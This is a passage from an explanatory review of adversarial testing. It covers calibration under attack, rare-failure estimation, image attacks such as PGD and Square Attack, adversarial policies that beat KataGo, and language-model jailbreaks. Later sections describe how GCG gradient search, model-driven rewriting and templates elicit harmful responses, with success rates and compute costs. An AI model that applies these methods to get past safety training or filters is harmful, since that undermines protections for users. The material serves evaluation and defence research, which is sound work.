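Gradient search shows less about calibration than about robustness. Obadinma and Zhu measured average confidence and how often answers changed, and didn't require the answer to stay the same. If a model is wrong more often after an attack, lower confidence may be appropriate. If the model was already overconfident, the attack could improve its calibration. To tell whether calibration improved or worsened, an evaluator would have to compare confidence with accuracy on the altered questions, as the image studies did.

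### Searching real data instead

An evaluator can also look for poor calibration without changing any input. A model may seem well calibrated overall because its overconfidence on some kinds of input cancels out its underconfidence on others. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions, all at 70% confidence. It gets 85% right in one group of 500 and 55% right in the other. Overall it is right 70% of the time and the ECE is zero, but within each group its confidence is off by 15 percentage points.

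If the evaluator knows the groups in advance, checking each one separately reveals the problem. In May 2026, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, proposed a way to find such groups when nobody has defined them. They want to estimate, for each input x,

$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y - f(X) \mid X = x\,\big]$$

where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and f is the model's confidence. A negative value means that the model is overconfident on inputs like x, and a positive value means that it is underconfident.

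A single answer provides little information about δ, because at 70% confidence the difference is +0.3 if the answer is correct and −0.7 if it is wrong. The method therefore averages over similar inputs. A small neural network learns to place inputs on a map, and the estimate at each point is a weighted average of the differences around it. The network is trained to make these local averages far from zero, which separates overconfident regions from underconfident ones.

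This search can also find patterns in chance results. If the network placed every input far from all the others, each local average would equal that input's own difference, and the map would show extreme miscalibration everywhere. Even with ten answers at 70% confidence, accuracy will typically differ from 70% by about 14 percentage points through luck alone, compared with about 1.4 points with 1,000 answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add a penalty for points with too few neighbours. They also choose the settings by checking whether correcting the confidence with the map improves the Brier score on data not used in training.

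They first tested the method on artificial data with three clusters. Predictions were overconfident in one cluster, underconfident in another and well calibrated in the third. Calibration looked nearly perfect on the standard diagram of confidence against accuracy, but the method recovered the pattern without being given the clusters. Its estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true values on held-out points.

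They then applied it to twelve language models on four benchmarks. Many combinations of model and benchmark had distinct regions of overconfidence and underconfidence, but others had a similar bias throughout. Where the regions were pronounced, correcting confidence locally reduced the error in badly calibrated areas more than temperature scaling did, because temperature scaling adjusts all answers with the same logits in the same way.

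Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's method uses gradients only to train the map. Every input it examines comes from the benchmark, so a region it finds is direct evidence of miscalibration on that kind of question, and the evaluator can estimate how common such questions are in the benchmark. The gradient searches measure how confidence responds to altered inputs that the data doesn't contain, which this method can't do.

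## Do failures found by search predict ordinary failures?

A failure found by gradient search is weak evidence of how often a model will fail in ordinary use. It proves that a failing input exists, but the rate of ordinary failures depends on how likely the model is to receive such an input. A network can have a failing input very close to every picture in a test set and still misclassify almost none of those pictures when a camera adds noise. To estimate the rate, an evaluator has to specify which inputs the model will receive and sample from them. When failures are rare, gradients can greatly reduce the computation needed for that sampling.

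### Noise and search at the same budget

Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, compared random noise with gradient search on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The noise test drew up to 700,000 random changes per picture and counted the picture as a failure if even one produced a wrong label. This rule favored noise, but noise still caused failures in far fewer pictures than gradient search did, and came close only at large budgets.

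Rossolini then measured what happens between pure noise and the exact change that a search finds. Let v be the direction of that change, scaled to length 1, and r its size. The test draws a noise value from a bell curve for every input value, adds κ (kappa) times v, and rescales the result to size r. The directional risk is the probability that the network then gives a wrong label:

$$R(\kappa) = \Pr\Big[\,f\Big(x + r\,\tfrac{\kappa v + z}{\|\kappa v + z\|}\Big) \text{ is wrong}\Big], \qquad z \sim N(0, I)$$

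At κ = 0 the change is pure noise, and as κ grows it approaches the change the search found. If the risk is already high at a low κ, many changes around that direction also cause errors. If the risk rises only at a high κ, the errors are confined to a small region around the change the search found.

Rossolini's reference point is the fourth root of the number of input values, about 20 for a 224-by-224 colour picture. At that point, the change is still mostly noise, at an angle of about 87 degrees to the search's direction. The table shows results for ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

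| Search | Success rate | Average risk at κ ≈ 20 | κ needed for a risk of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 90.9% | 0.144 | 33 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 100% | 0.036 | 135 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 0.031 | 165 |
| Rossolini's own search | 99.5% | 0.178 | 26 |

PGD with 20 steps caused an error on every image, but noise biased towards the directions it found caused an error only 3.1% of the time. Single-step FGSM caused an error on 91% of the images, and noise biased towards its directions did so 14.4% of the time. With a vision transformer, noise biased towards PGD's directions again caused fewer errors (1.9%) than noise biased towards FGSM's (8.1%).

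These percentages compare searches and are not failure rates under ordinary noise. Along any fixed direction, pure noise has a standard deviation of 1, so it would reach κ ≈ 20 by chance less than once in 10⁸⁰ draws. Rossolini describes the reference point as a convenience. The evidence for it is that ranking pictures by their risk at that κ still gives an order fairly similar to the one under pure noise, though the similarity is already falling quickly there.

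Two perturbations of the same size under the ℓ∞ norm can change a typical value by very different amounts. Gaussian noise rescaled so that its largest value is 8/255 has a typical value below 2/255, whereas FGSM moves every value by the full 8/255. The ordering still holds with an ℓ2 budget of 2, where noise and search have equal length. The risk there was 0.069 for 20-step PGD and 0.200 for FGSM.

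### Why the stronger search finds the less typical failure

If FGSM's single step is enough to cause an error, the loss probably rises fairly steadily in that direction, so a random change that points slightly the same way also raises the loss somewhat. PGD adjusts thousands of values together over many steps, so it can find failures that depend on a particular combination of changes, which noise easily disrupts. Rossolini similarly explains that PGD's objective is to cross the boundary between labels and does not favour wide failing regions over narrow ones.

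Rossolini's own search does favour wide regions. At each of its ten steps, it averages the gradients from ten noisy copies of the picture, most of them scattered around the current change. This made its directions the riskiest in the table, but it also made the search miss 0.5% of the pictures.

If the boundary between labels were flat, the distance to the nearest failure would predict the error rate under noise. For noise with standard deviation σ and an error rate of p, the boundary would be −σΦ⁻¹(p) away, by the same geometry as the certificates from randomised smoothing. With σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23 for an error rate of 1% and 0.60 for an error rate of one in a billion. The noise has a length of about 39 in a 224-by-224 colour picture, so a network that misclassifies only one noisy copy in a billion could still have a failure 65 times closer than the noise usually reaches. If the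 failure lies in a narrow region, noise will hit it even less often than the flat-boundary formula predicts.

A network's confidence may be a better guide to which pictures are at risk from noise. At κ = 5, close to pure noise, most high-risk pictures were ones the network had classified with low confidence. Large numbers of confident predictions became vulnerable only when κ reached about 50. Galil and El-Yaniv showed that confidence can become useless for ranking predictions, but only on pictures that a search had altered to cause this.

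### What a clean run of random tests proves

Suppose an evaluator draws n inputs at random from those the model will meet, and none of them causes a failure. If the failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.3%. After 700,000, the bound is about four in a million.

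Bounding the probability of failure at one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure, or about 35 days at a millisecond each. Estimating a probability that small to within 10% takes about 100 billion tests, because the number of samples needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the probability, as *Stein Variational Rare Event Simulation* (2023) notes. At that failure rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day would still fail about once a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, at the current scale of use, failures almost impossible to observe in testing will occur regularly after release.

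The rule of three bounds the failure rate only on the distribution that the evaluator sampled. The bound doesn't apply to inputs that an attacker chooses, or to inputs the model receives after the distribution changes.

### Sampling failures more often and correcting for it

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by drawing from a different distribution q, in which failures are common. Each failure then counts in proportion to how much less likely its input is under the original distribution p:

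$$\Pr[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}(x \text{ fails})\right]$$

Suppose a model fails only when a certain word fills all three gaps in a text, and the word has a 1% chance of appearing in each. The failure probability is one in a million. If the evaluator raises the chance to 50% per gap, one text in eight fails. The evaluator then weights each failure by (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008, and multiplying this by the failure rate of one in eight gives one in a million again. A thousand texts sampled this way are enough to estimate the probability to within about 8%. Plain sampling would need about 140 million texts for the same accuracy.

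It is hard to choose q without knowing where the failures are, but gradients help. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on small language models with one, two and four layers. They counted a model as failing when it chose a particular rare token as its next one. The inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as random English words or hexadecimal characters, with each token drawn independently. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, then selected target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

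One of their methods uses HotFlip's gradient estimate as a score sᵢ for how much each token would raise the target's logit at position i. It then draws high-scoring tokens more often:

$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\,\exp\!\big(s_i(x_i)/T\big)$$

A smaller T shifts the sampling more strongly. This method treats positions separately, so it can miss failures that need two tokens to occur together. The other method takes a random walk from text to text, using gradient-guided token swaps adapted from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), and scores each text as a whole.

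Both methods were more accurate than random sampling and than two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal values or logits. The simpler gradient method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models being less linear and depending more on combinations of tokens.

The accuracy figures depend on a correction that an evaluator could not make in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, for which the error measure is undefined, so the researchers fitted a curve that adjusted each method's outputs to the known probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduced a measure that accepts zeros and needs no such correction. On the same benchmark, both gradient-guided methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, which meant only that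 the sampler hadn't reached a failing input. Importance sampling is unbiased, but a single estimate can be far too low if the sampler misses failing inputs, as a search can.

Wu and Hilton give an extreme case, a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Their main extrapolation method follows this idea. It records the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and recombines the parts as if they were independent. With 65,536 records, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, in which even very rare outputs can appear. The two parts aren't independent, and Parulekar and Liu found that the method overestimates probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Overestimating may be the better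 error for an evaluator who would rather have a false alarm than miss a danger.

The benchmark's reference probabilities are imprecise for the rarest tokens. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so chance can easily shift its measured probability by half. The targets are also single tokens, which a developer could filter out, whereas the failures that matter usually involve long responses or actions.

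### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Splitting replaces one very unlikely event with a series of fairly likely ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied it to classifiers. They score each input by how far the leading wrong label is ahead of the correct one, so a score of zero or more is a failure. The estimate proceeds as follows:

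1. Draw many random inputs, for example by adding noise to a picture, and compute their scores.
2. Keep the highest-scoring 10% and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until the sample is back to its original size, then move each copy by a series of random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the score of the worst survivor.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the sample fails, and multiply the shares together.

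If each of six rounds keeps 10% of the sample and 40% of the final sample fails, the evaluator can estimate the probability of failure as 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or four in ten million, without having to wait for a rare event at any stage.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could fail and the other 328 could not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling missed eight of the rarest failures even with ten billion samples, and it took about three minutes per property, while splitting typically took about three seconds.

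If no failure exists, the sample would keep climbing but never reach zero, so the method stops once the estimated probability of failure falls below a chosen threshold. In one experiment the threshold was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A failure rarer than that would never matter under random noise, though an attacker might still find it. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest failure may be more relevant than the probability of failure when there is a capable attacker.

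Webb and colleagues moved their samples at random and suggested using gradients as a future improvement. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) did this in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*. They replaced the levels with weights that gradually favour inputs closer to failure, because gradients don't combine well with a hard cut-off, and used the input gradient to guide each move. On a digit classifier with noise of up to 0.15 per pixel, ten gradient-guided moves per stage gave the same estimate as the random method did with at least 500.

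The gradient-guided method's advantage over the original depended on how rare the failure was. On a linear model with a known answer, the advantage was small at a probability of one in a million and disappeared as the number of runs grew, but it remained clear at one in a trillion. On ResNet18, a network trained on ImageNet, the original method returned zero even with large samples, while the gradient-guided method produced an estimate. That comparison used a single picture, and nobody could check the estimate by plain sampling.

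Parulekar and Liu have since adapted splitting to language models by applying it to the model's internal values instead of its text, which avoids the problem of discrete tokens. Their gradient keeps those values close to ones that ordinary inputs produce, and only the rising levels move the sample towards the rare output. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. The method's accuracy depends on how well it describes ordinary internal values, and Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to errors in that description.

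In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample the model's responses without using gradients of the loss. They let the model write normally and periodically shift sampling towards unfinished responses that seem more likely to end in the failure, judging by the model's internal values. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, with large modern models as well as small ones.

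### Do small changes match any real threat?

How likely a failure is in ordinary use matters less when someone is trying to cause it, but an attacker may have no reason to keep the change to the input small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers would need a change that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the video to evade a copyright filter, because their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants self-driving cars to ignore a stop sign can knock it over. Yet more than fifty papers on defences had assumed that the attacker is given a random picture and can change it only slightly.

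Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with his colleagues about how much weight to give such errors. The changes that FGSM produces occupy no volume in the space of possible inputs, but an attacker can produce them at will. Goodfellow argued that the weight should depend on how often a deployed model will face an attacker. A defence that lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points on ordinary pictures and raises it by 45 points on attacked ones improves overall accuracy if more than 10% of the pictures come from attackers. For one defence in a published comparison that the paper reproduces, this threshold was 7.1%.

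Carlini and colleagues reply that a model which fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones. For an attacker who can edit the input freely, this follows almost by logic, because the small changes are among those available, and a model must resist them to resist that attacker. The reply is weaker for failures that happen by chance. Fog or sensor noise will practically never produce the exact pattern that PGD finds, so a model can fail the test and still be reliable in fog.

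A search that finds no failures is better evidence about the effect of random variation than one that finds some. When a strong search finds none, Carlini and colleagues count that as strong evidence that random variation within the allowed changes won't cause a failure either.

### Corruptions and natural shifts

Resistance to small changes often doesn't carry over to other kinds of change. Gilmer and colleagues tested the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which had kept most of its accuracy under searches with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They altered only background pixels (more than two pixels away from any bright part of the digit) but put no limit on how much each could change. The digits stayed legible, and accuracy fell to 0%. In a cruder attack, they drew a line across the picture at a random angle. This used no gradients and typically took six tries to cause an error.

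The benefit may not extend to larger changes of the same kind. Webb and colleagues followed a digit classifier through training that aimed to make it certifiably robust to changes of up to 0.1. Its probability of failing under random changes of up to 0.2 fell, but its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data.

For photographs, the usual test of accidental damage is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity. The same year, Dong Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy under noise and blur but reduced it under fog and changes in contrast. Their explanation was that the training makes a network less sensitive to fine detail, which noise and blur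 disturb, and more dependent on broad patterns, which fog and contrast changes disturb.

Natural shifts are differences between real collections of pictures, such as new photographs of the same kinds of object taken in other places or from other angles. In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Models with higher ordinary accuracy usually do better on shifted pictures too, so the researchers checked whether a model did better than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Models that were robust to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often did little or no better than predicted on natural shifts. The main approach that did help was training on larger and more varied datasets, which improved robustness in several cases but didn't completely close the gap between accuracy on ordinary and shifted pictures.

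An evaluator who cares about accidental failures therefore needs to test for them directly. Gilmer and colleagues suggest collecting several kinds of changes that preserve a picture's content, then training the model on some kinds and testing it on the others. They consider this more reliable than measuring worst-case accuracy with a search, because the result doesn't depend on how good the search was. The test still can't cover kinds of change that nobody thought to include.

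## How does gradient search compare with other ways of finding failures?

For an image classifier whose weights are available, gradient search is usually the strong test that needs the fewest resources. For game-playing agents and language models, other methods often find failures with fewer resources, or find failures that gradient search misses. The methods differ in the access and resources they need, the kinds of failure they find, and how much evidence a search that finds nothing gives that the model is reliable.

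| Method | Access needed | Cost | Typical failure | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search on images | Weights | Two to thousands of runs per picture | A small, finely tuned change | Fairly good evidence, if the search passes its own checks |
| Gradient search on text | Weights | About 1,000 to 256,000 runs per request | An odd string of tokens | Weak evidence |
| Random search by queries | The model's probabilities | Tens to thousands of runs per picture | A small change made of blocks | Weak evidence, but masked gradients aren't the cause |
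| Transfer from another model | A similar model | A search on that model, plus training it if none exists | A failure that both models share | Almost no evidence |
| Learned opponent | Many games against the agent | Days to years of GPU time | A strategy | Weak evidence, since the opponent may have stopped improving |
| Templates or rewriting by a model | Text output | A few runs per request | A readable request | The model resists those wordings |
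| Human testers | Text output | Minutes to hours of work | A readable and often new kind of request | Depends on the testers' skill and time |
| Random sampling | Any output | Grows as failures get rarer | An ordinary failure | An upper limit on the failure rate for those inputs |

The table leaves out formal verification, the only method for which finding nothing amounts to a proof.

### Random search with queries alone

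Square Attack, one of the four searches in AutoAttack, needs only the probabilities that a classifier returns. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe a version for an ℓ∞ budget that works like this:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each stripe's colour values up or down by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, set the change inside the square to either +ε or −ε.
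3. Run the classifier once. Keep the new square if it reduces the correct label's lead, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the classifier makes a mistake or the queries run out.

The third step separates this from adding random noise. To change the label of the linear cat classifier from earlier, about 81% of the 3,072 signs have to be right, and random signs almost never reach that. But a tester can start from random signs and try reversing each one in turn, keeping only the reversals that lower the score. Each trial takes one query, and after about 1,900 queries enough signs are right to change the label. Computing the gradient gives all 3,072 signs and takes as much work as running the model twice.

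The search needs far fewer queries than that on real image networks because the squares change many neighbouring values together. Most of these networks process an image through small square filters, so a uniform square has a large effect on them. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the search took 73 queries on average with uniform squares, and 401 when Andriushchenko and colleagues instead changed the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign.

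With a limit of 10,000 queries and a budget of 0.05, the search fooled ResNet-50 on every picture the network had classified correctly, using a median of 11 queries. The median for VGG-16 was one, so the opening stripes were usually enough. An older method that uses queries to estimate the gradient needed an average of 727 for ResNet-50. White-box access still saves work, since a single gradient step at a smaller budget fooled a ResNet-50 on most pictures in Rossolini's tests.

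Adversarially trained networks are harder to fool. On the digit network of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.25%, close to the best white-box result of 88.13%, but it could use up to a million queries per picture (50 restarts of 20,000 each). On the same group's CIFAR-10 network, gradient search did better in Croce and Hein's tests, and using Square Attack alone would have overstated robust accuracy by at least eight percentage points.

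Square Attack's main advantage is that gradient masking doesn't affect it. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested the digit network under an ℓ2 budget of 2, although its developers had trained it against ℓ∞ changes. PGD with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 59.8%, while one run of Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%. An evaluator who sees a gap like that can conclude that the gradient search has gone wrong, even without knowing the true robust accuracy.

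### Borrowing failures from another model

A tester without access to the weights can run a gradient search on a similar model and try the results on the target, using as few as one query per picture. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that comparing methods by query count leaves out the computation needed to train the substitute model, which is large for ImageNet-sized models. The tester can skip this training if someone has already published a suitable model.

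Transfer is less dependable for text. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) on an open substitute language model and gave the resulting texts to another model, Qwen3-8B. The texts produced harmful responses for 15% of the requests in one benchmark and 6% in a second. The search succeeded 99% of the time on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, which they name as the substitute in their results, though they name a different model in their description of the set-up.

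Success on the target rose during the first few steps and then levelled off, so further search on the substitute improved it little. The paper gives no result for a direct search on Qwen3-8B, so the 15% could mean that Qwen3-8B is fairly robust, or only that the two models fail on different texts.

### Training an opponent to beat one agent

In a board game, a failure is a lost game, which may result from hundreds of moves. The tester can't shift the board slightly in a useful direction, because only legal moves are allowed. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained an opponent specifically to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

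The researchers froze KataGo and trained the opponent against it with reinforcement learning, rewarding the opponent for winning. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but it couldn't see the weights or compute gradients through them, so training used only the gradients of the opponent's own network. An untrained opponent would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength and learned little, so they started with an early, weaker version of KataGo, then moved to stronger versions and let KataGo look further ahead.

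The first opponent beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. Training this opponent took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented this mistake and trained a second opponent, which took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The second opponent lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

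The opponent won 97% of games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Amateurs could easily beat the opponent, which had found a specific weakness in KataGo rather than become good at Go.

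People had played against KataGo and studied with it since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness. After the opponent revealed it, a Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top KataGo bot online, without a computer's help. A person couldn't learn and apply the pixel changes that PGD finds in the same way.

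The weakness was also more widespread than the opponent's low win rates against other programs suggested. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs, because it was still predicting KataGo's replies and so repeatedly mispredicted theirs. But human players who understood the strategy beat both programs and several others.

### When the opponent stops improving

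An opponent's win rate is only a lower bound on how often the agent can lose, because a better opponent may exist. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with three defences for Go programs.

KataGo's developer had tried the first defence, adding positions from the attack to the program's training. The retrained program never lost to the original opponent. Tseng and colleagues then trained that opponent further, using 8% as much computation as the defence had taken, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The second defence alternated between training the program and training its opponent for nine rounds. The final program beat all the earlier opponents, but a new one, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the program, won 81% of games at one setting. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer,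 but the same kind of attack beat that too.

During the nine rounds, three versions of the program had seemed fairly robust because the opponents trained against them won few games, but the last opponent beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that those versions were no more robust than the others and that their earlier opponents had become stuck during training. A PGD run can fail in the same way when it stops in a flat region, but repeating it takes seconds, while training another opponent may take months of GPU time.

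Measuring an agent's playing strength is a poor substitute for testing it against opponents trained to beat it. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that in *Legends of Code and Magic*, a card game researchers use to compare agents, agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against opponents trained to beat them. The paper used only one training run per agent, so some of the gap could be due to luck in how well each opponent learned.

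Some methods avoid training. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations in which an agent plays badly, without gradients or a learned opponent. This is faster than training an opponent, but an actual opponent would still have to create those situations.

### Three tests of language models on one cost scale

Researchers usually report how often an attack on a language model succeeds within a fixed number of attempts, even though one attempt may take far more computation than another. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count arithmetic operations and report the totals in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token.

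They ran three tests on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten steps per request:

- Gradient search with GCG, which tries 128 candidate texts at each step.
- Rewriting, in which a second language model reads the target's response and rewords the request.
- Templates, which place the request in one of eight ready-made framings, chosen at random.

On Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, gradient search used more compute than rewriting or templates and succeeded less often. It took about 400 TFLOPs per request to reach a 50% success rate, compared with 39 for rewriting and 23 for templates. After ten steps, gradient search had a success rate of 73%, compared with 97% for rewriting and 94% for templates. As usual with GCG, nearly all the optimisation compute went on running candidate texts, and only about 2% on computing gradients.

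Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The resources needed to reach a 50% success rate rose twentyfold for gradient search and 2.8-fold for templates between the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, and the one with seven billion. They conclude that size protects a model against resource-intensive attacks but does little against attacks that need few resources.

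Part of this contrast comes from how compute is counted. A model with 14 times as many parameters takes 14 times as much arithmetic to run, so the compute for gradient search would have risen about that much even with the same number of steps. The compute for templates includes the judge, which stays the same size, so it would have risen less. The success rates support the conclusion more directly. After ten steps, the success rate of gradient search was 99% on the smallest model and 73% on the largest, while the rate for templates fell only from 99% to 94%.

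### The tests can rank models differently

The same study compares Qwen3-4B with a version that its developers had given extra safety training. Whether that training helped depends on the test. Under gradient search, the safer model appeared much easier to attack, with the success rate rising from 0.36 to 0.67, but under rewriting the rate fell from 0.98 to 0.75. With templates, it barely changed (0.86 to 0.83). On a second benchmark, which shares some requests with the first, the success rate again rose under gradient search (0.28 to 0.63) and fell under rewriting (0.96 to 0.74).

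Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training used hostile requests in natural language, while GCG produces strings unlike any of those requests. This could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but it doesn't explain why the model got worse.

The tests sometimes agree. All three showed the same broad pattern across four versions of Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published each stage of its training. The version with no safety or instruction training failed on every request. The version trained only on example answers was the most resistant, and later training stages reduced its resistance.

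The main caveat is that the gradient search was short. It ran for ten steps with 128 candidates each, for a total of 1,280 candidates, or 0.5% of GCG's usual 256,000. Each step replaces one token, so at least half of the 20 added tokens were still the exclamation marks the search started with.

The 0.36 for the original Qwen3-4B is therefore a lower bound from a very short search, and it does not show that the model is robust to gradients. A full search might succeed on nearly every request for both versions, or reverse their order. Still, the safety-trained version failed sooner under the same short search. The compute figures for Qwen2.5-7B depend less on the ten-step limit, because that model reached 50% before the search hit the limit. By the paper's formula, 400 TFLOPs is enough for only two or three steps on a model of that size.

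The rewriting test probably has the opposite bias, because the judge sees the reworded request and the response but not the original request. In one example from the paper, a request about downloading pirated files gradually turned into a question about sharing open-source software. The model gave an ordinary answer, and the judge counted it as a success for the attack. If this happened often, the success rates of 97% and 98% are too high, and some of rewriting's efficiency advantage comes from drifting towards easier questions.

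All ten models were small and open, with at most eight billion parameters, so the costs say little about the strongest current systems.

### Where people still do better

Like Rando and colleagues, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that expert humans are often better than algorithms at finding failures in language models, the reverse of the pattern for images. They tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each, using gradient search, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and human testers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the reported attack success rates for the majority had originally been near zero.

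Nasr and colleagues call gradient methods for text, where every change swaps a whole token, "still unreliable", and they generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. But in one direct comparison, against a defence that adds protective wording to the prompt, gradient search succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. The researchers chose the method they expected to work best against each defence, so their results don't show how often gradient search would have failed against the other defences.

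The researchers ran the human tests as an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The algorithm therefore missed failures that people could find. This doesn't show that a typical tester would beat the algorithm, because the comparison sets hundreds of people against a single algorithm and doesn't match their costs. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand, which makes these success rates more trustworthy than those that rest on an automated judge alone.

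The two studies disagree about whether the computation an attack requires should count when judging a defence. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real attackers have limited resources, so a defence that greatly increases the computation needed may be as useful as one that makes attacks fail. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and say that a defence isn't truly secure if a cluster of GPUs can overcome it in a day. Computation is a reasonable measure for a developer who wants to discourage casual misuse, but a poor one when a single success could do great harm or when an attacker can find a failure once and share it. It also ignores the work of human testers, so their attacks would appear to take almost no effort.

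### The price of a failure found by hand

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much effort people need to find a model's failures. They trained a classifier to filter stories written by a language model, rejecting any new sentence in which someone got hurt. About 2.4% of the unfiltered sentences described an injury, and the filter reduced this to about 0.003% with a strict threshold.

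To find the remaining failures, the researchers hired contractors and gave them a tool that was partly a gradient search. The tool used the classifier's gradients to highlight the words that most affected its score, and offered replacements for any word, ranked by how much each would lower that score. The contractor chose among them and made sure that the sentence still described an injury. This division of labour suits text well, because no loss function could reliably judge whether the meaning had been preserved.

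Redwood first presented the tool as making failures about a thousand times cheaper to find. At a failure rate of 0.003%, a tester sampling at random would have to label about 30,000 sentences to find one failure, at a cost of about $10,000. A contractor using the tool found one every 13 minutes, at a cost of about $8.

The researchers later corrected this comparison because most of the saving came from looking for failures on purpose, not from the tool. Contractors without the tool took 20 minutes on average to find a failure, which costs about $12 at the same hourly rate. Deliberate searching therefore accounts for nearly all of the drop from $10,000, and the tool for the last $4 or so. In dmz (2022), *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, the team estimated the tool's benefit at about a factor of two and said the tone of its original announcement had been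 too positive.

The $8 spent on random sampling and the $10,000 spent on contractors also bought different kinds of examples. Random sampling finds sentences that the language model would write, while the contractors could write anything, including sentences that the model would almost never produce. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline, with an injury that the text only hinted at. With the tool, one researcher took around 40 minutes to create a flagrant failure, in which a character plainly dies. dmz suspects that the tool's advantage is larger for such failures, which take many rounds of word replacement, but the team didn't measure it.

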